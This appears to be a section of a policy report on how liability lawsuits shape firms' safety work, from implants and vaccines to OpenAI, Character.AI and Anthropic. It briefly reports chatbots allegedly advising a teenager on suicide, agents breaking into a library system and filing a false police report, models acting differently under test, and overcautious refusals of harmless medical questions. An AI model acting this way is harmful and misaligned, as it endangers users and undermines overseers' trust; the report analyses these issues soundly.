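Viscusi and Moore compared different firms using data from 1980 to 1984, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. They also found that industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales, which could mean that research attracts lawsuits. Viscusi concedes in a later article, *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, that causality is difficult to sort out.

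The result is also hard to apply to AI because Viscusi and Moore counted all research on products, whether it made them safer or just better. An AI lab could raise its research spending by 15 percent and put all of the extra money into stronger models.

Changes in state law provide somewhat better evidence of cause and effect. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, cite their earlier finding that companies patented fewer medical devices when US states made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that reduce injuries, and that this demand falls when the law protects doctors.

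### The suppliers that abandoned implant makers

The same two economists found the opposite effect when people sued a company that had little to do with the product. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and had far more money. They filed 651 lawsuits on behalf of 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses.

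DuPont won every case that went to trial, but doing so took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the joints. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. The refusals also affected companies that made heart valves and pacemakers, not just those that made jaw implants.

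Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. A supplier charges implant makers a price p, they buy 1 − p units, and the supplier expects to lose l in legal costs on every unit. Its profit is (p − l)(1 − p), which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2. Without liability, the price is 0.50 and implant makers buy 0.50 units. If l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75, they buy 0.25 units, and their spending on innovation also halves. Once l reaches 1, no price earns a profit and the supplier leaves. Suppliers gave up almost no revenue by leaving, because sales of polymers for implants came to about 0.005 percent of what they earned from other industries.

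Galasso and Luo used 46,645 medical device patents that companies applied for between 1985 and 1995. They compared the change in implant patents after 1990 with the change in other device patents, leaving out jaw and breast implants because demand for those had probably fallen anyway. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. The two groups had moved together before 1990, but the gap then widened as more suppliers left, and by 1995 it was four times as large as in its first year.

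American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. This difference supports the supply explanation, because both groups faced American liability law when they sold implants in the US. Polymer research did not decline even at DuPont, which patients had sued, though DuPont's former customers invented less.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers that play no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo don't claim to have measured how much of the recovery the law caused. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the benefit of avoiding any injuries those devices might have caused.

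DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, so a modest legal bill was enough to make it leave that market. By contrast, it decided to keep releasing C8, a chemical on which large yearly profits depended.

Galasso and Luo expect the same problem in AI and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many companies building products are small enough to go bankrupt. If a start-up built a medical assistant on a frontier lab's model, harmed patients and failed, the patients' lawyers would have good reason to sue the lab. A lab that earns only a few thousand dollars from the start-up may prefer to stop serving medical companies.

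### Radiation overdoses and safer scanners

In October 2009 Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. Its staff had set up a CT scanner incorrectly. Similar cases emerged elsewhere, and the New York Times published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation over the next two years.

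In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2019), Galasso and Luo studied what the makers of scanners and X-ray machines did next. They compared eight categories of patents on reducing radiation risk, such as shielding and exposure control, with 132 categories on other features of the same machines. From 2010 to 2015, there were about 110 percent more patents in the eight categories than the comparison group's trend would predict. The estimate is based on only 234 patents, and the increase was smaller, between 36 and 87 percent, when they used other types of medical device as the comparison.

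Applications to sell new radiation devices also rose, by 30 percent relative to other devices. Nearly all of the increase came from products whose applications mentioned the radiation dose.

Some improvements were easy, such as an on-screen warning when a dose passed a set limit. Others relied on iterative reconstruction, a method that builds the image by starting with a guess and improving it step by step, and that can cut the dose by up to 90 percent. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to process a single slice of the image, while the usual method took 30 seconds. Computers had since become much faster, but radiologists still found the images from the first new versions artificial and hard to read.

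Galasso and Luo attribute these inventions to customers' greater fear of radiation. No change in liability law prompted the inventions, and the FDA concluded that the manufacturers had broken none of its regulations. After 2010, American doctors ordered about 20 percent fewer high-radiation scans for Medicare patients than the trend in other scans would predict. But hospitals became more likely to replace their CT scanners, partly because safer machines would reduce the hospitals' own liability.

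Similarly, the travel agencies in Tsoy's model want a safer chatbot because they pay for its mistakes. Businesses that buy AI models could push labs toward safety work in the same way if they can tell which model is safer. Hospitals can do this with scanners by comparing radiation doses before they buy.

### What device makers do while a lawsuit lasts

The implant and scanner studies each follow one unusual event. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) looked for a more general pattern in lawsuits against device makers themselves. They followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020 and focused on mass litigation, in which one federal judge handles many patients' cases together. Sixteen of the companies faced such litigation, with about 215,000 individual cases in total.

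During litigation, a company became about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the type at issue. In a normal year it had a 37 percent chance of filing at least one application, which implies about 22 percent during a lawsuit. Competitors selling the same type of device slowed down about half as much, but the slowdown did not spread to other types. The delay was long because such litigation lasts about seven years on average, and companies returned to their normal rate around the second year after it ended.

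Companies may have held back new products during litigation partly because patients' lawyers could use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. How far courts allow this varies by state, but lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product while being sued, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies do worry about it. The timing fits this explanation, because companies resumed introducing new products after the litigation ended, whether it had been short or long.

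The companies filed no fewer patents overall, however, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Of the problems reported with products they introduced during and after litigation, a smaller proportion involved injury or death. That evidence is weaker, because Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, and doctors may have stopped using the suspect types on their sickest patients.

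A product that sells well might attract both lawsuits and new versions, so Galasso and Luo also looked for changes in litigation that had little to do with the products. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA collected 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database that it kept from the public. Only the reports that lawyers could read were associated with more lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in Riegel v. Medtronic that patients could not use state law to challenge device features that the FDA had approved in its strictest review, and litigation over those devices fell. Both comparisons also found that litigation reduces new products, and suggested that the true effect is larger than 40 percent.

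For AI labs, the most important result may be that the slowdown stayed within one type of product. A device maker sued over hip joints can go on selling heart valves, but a similar pause would affect most of the business of a lab that sells one family of models. The lab would probably keep releasing models because it couldn't wait seven years.

### Vaccines and the compensation scheme of 1986

American vaccine makers faced something closer to an industry-wide crisis. Starting in the 1970s, courts held some of them liable for rare side effects of properly made vaccines when nobody had warned the patient or parents directly. In 1976, insurers refused to cover a mass swine flu vaccination campaign, which went ahead only after Congress directed injury claims to the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

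The worst wave of lawsuits concerned DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough that parents blamed for permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court recounted the history in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011). Parents filed nine lawsuits from 1978 to 1981 and were filing more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short. By 1986 Lederle was charging $11.40 a dose and setting aside about $8 of that for lawsuits.

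Later research found little support for the claim that DTP causes permanent brain damage. As with DuPont's polymer, the cost of defending lawsuits over the product drove companies away before anyone had established whether it had caused the alleged harm.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most of these claims out of the ordinary courts. Families first apply to a federal compensation program, which pays for recognized injuries whether or not anyone was careless. A tax on each dose funds the program, and the law caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000. Families can reject the result and sue, but manufacturers are not liable for unavoidable side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. In Bruesewitz, the Supreme Court read this as ruling out any claim that a company should have designed a safer vaccine.

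The law kept the remaining manufacturers in the market, and research also grew. In a 2004 study, the economist Amy Finkelstein examined the effects of three policies and, according to Galasso and Luo, found a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. One policy was the liability protection of 1986. The other two increased demand, through a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and through Medicare coverage of flu shots. Finkelstein's result is good evidence that companies do more vaccine research when they expect to earn more from vaccines, but it does not show how much of the increase came from the liability protection.

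It is also unclear whether protection from lawsuits made vaccines safer. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects had been in use in Japan since 1981, but the FDA did not license one for American infants until 1996. Lawsuits over design might have led to an earlier license, or might have driven the last manufacturer out of the market first. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent in Bruesewitz that, without such suits, nobody makes sure that manufacturers keep up with advances in science. The 1986 Act did improve monitoring of side effects by requiring doctors and manufacturers to report them, and the government set up a national database for these reports in 1990.

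### Merck's Vioxx settlement

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a clinical trial found that long-term users had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients taking a placebo. Around 27,000 lawsuits followed. Merck fought them one at a time, won most of the trials and spent more than $1 billion on its defense. In November 2007, it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims.

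The payout was about as much as Merck spent on research in 2007, and a fifth of its sales that year. Its research budget still grew, from around $4 billion in 2004 to nearly $4.9 billion in 2007, and stayed close to that level in 2008. Part of the growth came from buying smaller companies whose drugs were still in development. Without a comparison group, we can't know what Merck would have spent if it hadn't been sued, but the payout did not force it to cut research.

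This fits the argument that a debt for past conduct changes little at a company that can easily pay it. Merck paid out of its own funds, while some later defendants in opioid and talc cases tried to put their assets out of plaintiffs' reach. Vioxx had been off the market for three years when Merck settled, so new safety work on the drug could not have lowered the bill. Losing the drug also cost Merck more than the settlement, since Vioxx had been bringing in $2.5 billion a year.

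Safety monitoring changed after Vioxx, but mainly because of a new law. In September 2007, six weeks before Merck's settlement, President George W. Bush signed a law that let the FDA order safety studies of drugs already on sale, starting in March 2008. The law also required the agency to build a system for finding side effects in medical records. Lawmakers were reacting to the drug's withdrawal and the public hearings about it, not to the settlement.

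The expectation of future lawsuits may still have made drug companies more careful, though one company's accounts cannot show whether it did. It may also have made some of them less willing to investigate their own products, as tobacco companies had been.

### Hospitals without shareholders

Companies facing the same legal threat may react differently because they have different goals. In *Response to the Risk of Service Liability*, Cho and Zhou compared private American hospitals between 1997 and 2006, using their medical spending, malpractice awards in each state and changes in state law. Not-for-profit hospitals responded more aggressively to malpractice risk than for-profit ones, which Cho and Zhou attribute partly to greater concern about reputation.

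A stronger response to liability does not necessarily improve safety. Doctors who fear lawsuits often order tests and treatments that do little for the patient, which is called defensive medicine. Campbell and colleagues describe a study by Kessler and McClellan of elderly patients with serious heart disease. In states that reduced doctors' liability, spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the extra spending at not-for-profit hospitals may have been equally unhelpful.

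Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. They may not behave like the not-for-profit hospitals, however, because they have investors who expect a return and the hospitals have no shareholders. The hospitals' concern about reputation is the part of the finding most likely to apply to the labs. A lab that has told customers and recruits that it puts safety first loses more from a lawsuit that casts doubt on that claim. That could lead it to fund better testing, or to practice the AI version of defensive medicine, in which a chatbot refuses harmless medical questions and adds warnings that most users ignore.

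### When companies redesign, wait or leave

A company's choice depends heavily on how its legal costs compare with what the product earns. Merrell Dow had not yet lost a case over Bendectin, then the only drug with FDA approval for morning sickness, but it stopped making the drug after spending almost a year's worth of Bendectin sales on legal costs.

| Product | Legal cost compared with sales of the product | What the company did |
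| --- | --- | --- |
| Bendectin (Merrell Dow) | Defense costs of almost one year's sales | Stopped making it |
| Vioxx (Merck) | Settlement of about two years' sales | Had already withdrawn it; kept up its research budget |
| DTP vaccine (Lederle) | Potential liability of 200 years' sales | Raised the price and stayed, while two competitors left |
| Polymer for jaw implants (DuPont) | Defense costs thousands of times total sales | Stopped supplying permanent implants |

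These amounts are not strictly comparable, since Lederle's is an estimate of what it might owe and the others are sums that companies paid. All are far above the "low to moderate" costs at which Viscusi and Moore found more research. Companies tended to leave the market when legal costs were large compared with the product's earnings and they had plenty of other business. Lederle was the exception, perhaps because it could pass the cost on once its competitors had left.

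Safer designs came when engineers already had a way to reduce the harm and customers were willing to pay for it. Galasso and Luo similarly argue in their study of scanners that fear of a product increases innovation overall only if its current safety is well below what is technically possible. If it is already close to that limit, companies mostly abandon the riskier projects. AI labs have some fairly simple measures, such as age checks and better filters for conversations about suicide, and lawsuits may well speed those up. But nobody has a complete, ready-made solution for an agent that finds its own way around restrictions.

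The effect of a lawsuit also depends on who is suing and where. A drug company sells much the same product across the country, so one state's law gives it little reason to change the product. Galasso and Luo report that Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, found that shifting liability onto a national manufacturer in one small state can even increase sales of a harmful product there, because the doctors who prescribe it bear less of the risk while the manufacturer's price hardly changes. An AI lab also sells much the same model everywhere, so a claim from one state probably has less effect than the same claim from forty.

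### Why AI labs are a different case

Manufacturers need approval before they can sell drugs and high-risk devices. A regulator has therefore reviewed clinical trials and rejected some of the most dangerous products before anyone sues, which leaves courts to deal with only what the regulator missed. Approval can also protect the manufacturer from liability, as it did for some devices after the Riegel ruling. American AI labs can release a model without any comparable approval, so courts also have to deal with dangers a regulator might have caught, and labs can't cite an approved standard in their defense.

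Medical harms are also easier to count. The trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx compared heart attacks in people taking the drug and people taking a placebo. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, some of them will kill themselves for reasons unrelated to it, and there is no placebo group to show how many. A lab may know from chat logs what its model said before a death but still have little idea how many deaths a new safeguard would prevent, which makes it hard to compare the safeguard's cost with the damages it would avoid.

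Finally, a lab can't leave a dangerous use as completely as DuPont left implants, where it could simply refuse orders. A lab can ban medical advice in its terms of service, close the accounts of medical start-ups and train its model to decline some questions, but the model would still contain medical knowledge, and users could get at it by describing their symptoms in a story or a homework problem. Removing that knowledge would make the model worse at biology, and probably at much else that customers pay for. Withdrawal, the most common response in the table, would therefore often mean withdrawing the entire model.

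## What AI labs changed after being sued over harm to users

A chatbot maker that can't remove a dangerous use can still exclude the users most at risk. In November 2025, Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters, barred anyone under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Families had been suing it for a year. OpenAI faces many more suits of this kind, but it kept its teenage users and added safeguards. Both companies became more careful after being sued, but it is harder to tell how much of the change the lawsuits caused, or whether the companies reassigned much money or staff as part of it.

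### How Character.AI gave up its youngest users

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology. The day she sued, Character.AI announced pop-up messages that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide hotline. Two families in Texas sued in December, and within days the company announced a more restrictive model for teenagers. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

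When Character.AI announced the ban on open-ended chats, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. California had passed a law on companion chatbots earlier that month, and two US senators had introduced a bill the day before to keep minors off such chatbots. The company said that less than a tenth of its users were under 18. It gave up a small part of its business to reduce a large legal risk, much as DuPont had done with implants.

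### OpenAI's safeguards

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide methods and offered to help draft a note. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, and it promised parental controls. The company had planned to write about this after its next major update, but published the post early because of "recent heartbreaking cases".

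OpenAI had begun some of this work before the Raines sued. In September, a week after the suit, it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had started building tools for families earlier in the year. GPT-5, released in early August, already gave poor answers in mental health emergencies at least 25 percent less often than GPT-4o, the older model that many of the families blame. But the suit, or the publicity around it, probably made OpenAI move faster. The same post laid out a plan for the next 120 days and promised parental controls within a month.

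Seven more suits followed on 6 November, four over suicides and three over delusions and other psychological harm. In one, Zane Shamblin's parents blame ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o for their 23-year-old son's mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, sued over her death. The estate argued that she never used ChatGPT and could not protect herself from what it was telling him (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

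The table shows when OpenAI first announced its main safeguards and when it delivered them.

| Safeguard | First announced | Available to users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parental controls | 26 August 2025 | September 2025 |
| Model update for delusions and other distress | 26 August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Age prediction | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Trusted contact for adults | 26 August 2025, as an idea | May 2026 |

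Age prediction estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and applies stricter limits if so. A trusted contact is a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect signs of danger (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI had announced all four changes before the seven lawsuits filed in November. The later suits may have kept up the pressure to deliver them, but they did not lead to an obviously new kind of safeguard. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT keep track of earlier warning signs, but even these address a weakness the company had admitted on the day the Raines sued. This is roughly what the precaution formula predicts for a lab that has already adopted the cheapest safeguards.

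The October update changed how the model behaved. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. According to The Decoder, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77 to 91 percent on a test of conversations about suicide and from 50 to 97 percent on a test of emotional dependency. OpenAI designed these tests and decided what counted as acceptable. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found a smaller improvement, with GPT-5 giving 39 to 52 percent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o.

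OpenAI took longer to retire GPT-4o itself. It had removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back after paying users complained. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, more than five months after the Raines sued. OpenAI said it did this because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, so 0.1 percent could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Outside developers could still use the model in their own products.

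### The cases in December 2026

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court combined twelve of the cases for pretrial purposes, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families can rely on strict liability for a defective design if it is a product, but would have to prove that the company was careless if it is a service, as OpenAI argues.

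A newer case shows the limits of the safeguards. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls and age prediction, and it had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT more than two months earlier. His family alleges that the chatbot drew him into dark philosophical conversations and did not stop when he asked whether he should kill himself. His father says the family had never worried about ChatGPT. Parental controls work only if a parent links the two accounts, and a parent who sees no danger has little reason to do that. The case also tests liability for future conduct, because when Mathias died, OpenAI had been telling the public for eight months that it knew about the problem.

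The eight state suits of 14 October 2026, together with Florida's, will put similar consumer-protection claims before nine state courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and giving its app a misleading age rating, and point out that users can easily get around some of its safeguards. A weak safeguard can therefore add to a company's legal exposure if the company has advertised it as protection. OpenAI could respond by strengthening its safeguards or promising less. Less than two months after the eight suits were filed, it was too early to tell which it would choose.

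Courts can also order a company to act without waiting for a verdict on damages. In April 2026, the week after an alleged stalker's former girlfriend sued OpenAI, a California judge required the company to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order cost OpenAI almost nothing because the company had already suspended the account, but it applied immediately, whereas an award of damages might have taken years.

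### Did staff and money move?

OpenAI has not published what it spent on these safeguards, so any estimate is rough. Even if each of the 170 experts worked for 50 hours at $200 an hour, they would have cost $1.7 million. In December 2025 OpenAI also offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. Together, these sums are about 0.03 percent of its 2025 revenue. OpenAI probably spent much more on salaries for the engineers who built the safeguards.

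The safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI sends some conversations with people in acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. If one conversation in a thousand goes to a model that needs ten times as much computing, total computing use rises by 0.9 percent. The August 2026 monitoring, which mainly covered agents, added about 20 percent.

The best-documented orders to OpenAI's staff in late 2025 concerned competition. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for its investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In October, while the company was working on its responses to distress, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". According to the extracts in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*,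 he told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on improving ChatGPT through the first quarter of 2026.

Safety limits can therefore create pressure to loosen them. If a safer chatbot is less engaging, the lab loses users to rivals, and its managers see that loss long before they know what a lawsuit will cost. In the same October, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some limits it had introduced over mental health concerns, because he believed it had dealt with the serious problems. He also promised an "adult mode" with erotic conversations for verified adults.

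OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it in March 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports that a spokesperson said of one delay that the company wanted to work on the model's intelligence and personality first. OpenAI shelved the feature after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some investors may have been thinking of the lawsuits, but competing demands on engineers' time had already delayed the feature for months.

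### Press, regulators and rivals

OpenAI also faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers in the weeks after the Raines sued. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Adam Raine's father testified in the Senate that month. In October California passed its law on companion chatbots, which requires their makers to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and lets people sue for violations.

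OpenAI's rivals also added safeguards. In August 2025, after Reuters published Meta's internal rules, the company restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers. In December, Anthropic, which isn't a defendant in any of the cases above, described new software that detects conversations about suicide and shows users where to find help. The whole industry was under pressure, so OpenAI would probably have added some of its safeguards even without the lawsuits.

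But the lawsuits can also make a rival more cautious, as Galasso and Luo found among device makers. A lab that reads the Raines' complaint can see what a jury might ask about its own chatbot. Much of the press coverage also came from the lawsuits, because families' complaints quote long passages from private chats that reporters would otherwise never have seen. This makes it almost impossible to measure the effects of publicity and litigation separately.

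### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Labs sometimes take much more expensive precautions without citing a lawsuit. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

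At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in nearly $8 billion every six weeks. If the six-week training delay eventually costs it even 5 percent of that, it would lose about $400 million, probably far more than OpenAI spent on parental controls. The benefit is also uncertain. In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although what Anthropic does with the six weeks may matter more.

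Legal worries could still have played a part. Anthropic had just listed its shares, so it had new investors who could sue if something went wrong, and a company facing lawsuits may not want to say that the suits made it more careful. But no family is suing Anthropic over the security or alignment of a model it hasn't trained yet. The simpler explanation is that its managers worry about the dangers themselves, or about how an accident would affect regulation and the company's reputation.

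### The safety work that lawsuits reward

A family that sues over a suicide can name the victim and show a jury the chat logs, but nobody can do this for a pandemic that an AI model might help start in 2029. If a lab's managers fund safety work according to how much it saves in damages, they will spend too little on research into catastrophic risks.

Suppose an employee who works on suicide prevention prevents $4 million of harm a year, all of which the lab would otherwise have to pay for. A colleague who works on catastrophic risks prevents $20 million of expected harm a year but saves the lab only $1 million, because the lab could never pay for a catastrophe in full. Moving the colleague to suicide prevention would save the lab another $3 million a year but increase expected harm by $16 million. The move would not change the lab's total spending on safety, and more lawsuits over chatbots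 would make it more attractive.

One reply is that the same tools can serve both purposes. In August 2025, OpenAI already had a small team that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and the team could ban those users or alert the police. The software that finds those conversations could also be used to find someone planning a biological attack. Safety summaries might help catch a user who spreads a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that it was testing its models on long simulated conversations about mental health, and an agent that works for days also needs long tests.

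The overlap between suicide prevention and catastrophic-risk research is far from complete. Better responses to suicidal users don't prevent the theft of a model, and they reveal little about whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. In the example, moving the colleague would do harm unless suicide prevention delivered at least 80 percent of the benefit of catastrophic-risk research. If the lab hired an additional person instead, any overlap would be a gain. So the reply depends mostly on whether lawsuits lead labs to spend new money on safety or to reassign existing staff, and the figures that labs publish aren't enough to determine which happens.

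The gap may also narrow as agents cause more damage. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, the company can sue, and better containment would also help prevent much worse accidents. Iowa's claim over how OpenAI tests its agents already gives labs a reason to do this kind of work.

In November 2026 four advocacy groups went further and asked a San Francisco court to act against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over catastrophic risk itself. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the labs have no realistic plan for controlling their systems, and cite incidents in which agents tried to break into a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the labs' leaders, including Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's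 future goes "really, really badly".

The groups want an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, rather than damages. This avoids the problem that no lab could pay for a catastrophe. An order that delayed all five companies equally would also work like the binding rule in the race example. However, the case faces a serious obstacle because, under the California law it relies on, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property through the defendants' conduct. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting resources to fight a harmful practice, but future deaths alone would not be enough.

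### After the penalties are set

Companies that become more cautious because of lawsuits may become less cautious once the lawsuits end. *The Mitigation of Reputational Risk via Responsive CSR* (Choi, Cook and colleagues, 2021) studied American companies whose shareholders brought class actions against them, using data from 2001 to 2013. It measured corporate social responsibility with a score that adds up a company's good marks for community relations, diversity, the environment and human rights, and subtracts its bad ones. The average score was 0.214. After a suit, companies scored 0.114 higher than comparable companies that had not been sued, a difference equal to 53 percent of the average.

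The extra good marks came mainly from diversity and from community work such as charitable giving. The companies' bad marks also rose. Positive news about the companies peaked around the time the scandal broke and began to rise again about three months after the lawsuit. Scores then stayed high until courts and regulators had set the penalties, usually two to three years after the filing. By the third year, the sued companies scored lower than the others.

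The rise and fall appeared only in companies based in more liberal or more urban states, where Choi and colleagues expected the public to care more about social responsibility. They also found that sued companies advertised more. Both results suggest that managers were trying to limit the damage to their reputations, rather than that they had a genuine change of heart and then ran out of money for it.

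AI labs may behave differently from the sued companies that Choi and colleagues studied. Shareholder suits usually end in one settlement, while new families keep suing OpenAI. The study's main score also leaves out product safety, and when the researchers looked at products separately, sued companies did worse than others. But OpenAI changed the product that people were suing over. Its advisory council and research grants look more like the community work in the study than its parental controls do.

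Parental controls and age prediction are fairly cheap to maintain once built, and removing them would help the next family that sued. OpenAI could more easily cut back on the reviewers who read alerts, or on experts' checks of each new model, because users would not see the difference. California's law limits such cuts somewhat by requiring makers of companion chatbots to keep their procedure for suicidal users, whether or not anyone is suing them, and to report on it every year from July 2027.

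## Why liability can discourage a firm from studying its own risks

When a lab pays experts to check its models or reviewers to read alerts, it creates records that plaintiffs can obtain in discovery. A lab that did neither would have no such records to hand over, so the threat of large damages gives labs a reason to learn less about their own products.

A study that finds a danger increases what a company will owe if it leaves the danger in place, because a company's own research is the best evidence of what it knew. A jury deciding whether a company was negligent considers what the company knew, or should have known, about the danger, and punitive damages depend even more on what it knew. These rules are sensible, and most people would agree that a company that understood a risk and did nothing deserves a harsher penalty than one that made an honest mistake.

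### When it pays not to test

Suppose a lab suspects that its model has a serious flaw. There is a 20 percent chance that the flaw is real, and if it is, it will cause an accident unless the lab repairs it. After an accident, the lab would owe $1 billion if it had not known about the flaw, because victims would find it hard to prove carelessness. It would owe $4 billion if it had known and done nothing. The lab could run a free and perfectly accurate test to find out whether the flaw is real.

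If the lab doesn't test, its expected cost is 20 percent of $1 billion, or $0.2 billion. If it tests and finds the flaw, it will make any repair that costs less than $4 billion. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, in billions of dollars.

| | Lab doesn't test | Lab tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair costs $0.5 billion | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Repair costs $2 billion | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Repair costs $2 billion, and a lab that never tested also owes $4 billion | 0.8 | 0.4 |

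In the first two rows, the lab tests only if it expects the repair to cost less than $1 billion, which is what it would owe for an accident it knew nothing about. It therefore looks only for problems that are cheap to fix. Raising the penalty for known dangers, even from $4 billion to $40 billion, wouldn't help. A lab that found the flaw would still repair it for $2 billion, so testing would still cost $0.4 billion.

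This ignorance does harm when the victims' losses exceed the cost of the repair. If the accident costs them only $1 billion, a $2 billion repair isn't worth making, and society loses nothing when the lab doesn't test. But if they lose $3 billion and can recover only a third of it from a lab that didn't know about the risk, the repair is worth making and the lab still won't test.

Courts can change this by treating a failure to test as severely as a failure to act, as in the last row. This only works if they recognize that the lab should have run the test. If a court does so with probability q, not testing costs 0.2 × (1 + 3q) billion dollars, which exceeds $0.4 billion once q is above one in three. A probability that high seems achievable for a familiar danger, because an expert witness can tell the jury which test other labs run. It is much less likely for a danger that nobody has described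 yet.

American law already gives manufacturers a duty to test their products. In Borel v. Fibreboard, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court recognized that duty and held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. A company can't always excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals don't test either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. But these cases concern ordinary damages. Punitive damages still depend mostly on what managers knew, so these cases don't eliminate the gap between $1 billion and $4 billion.

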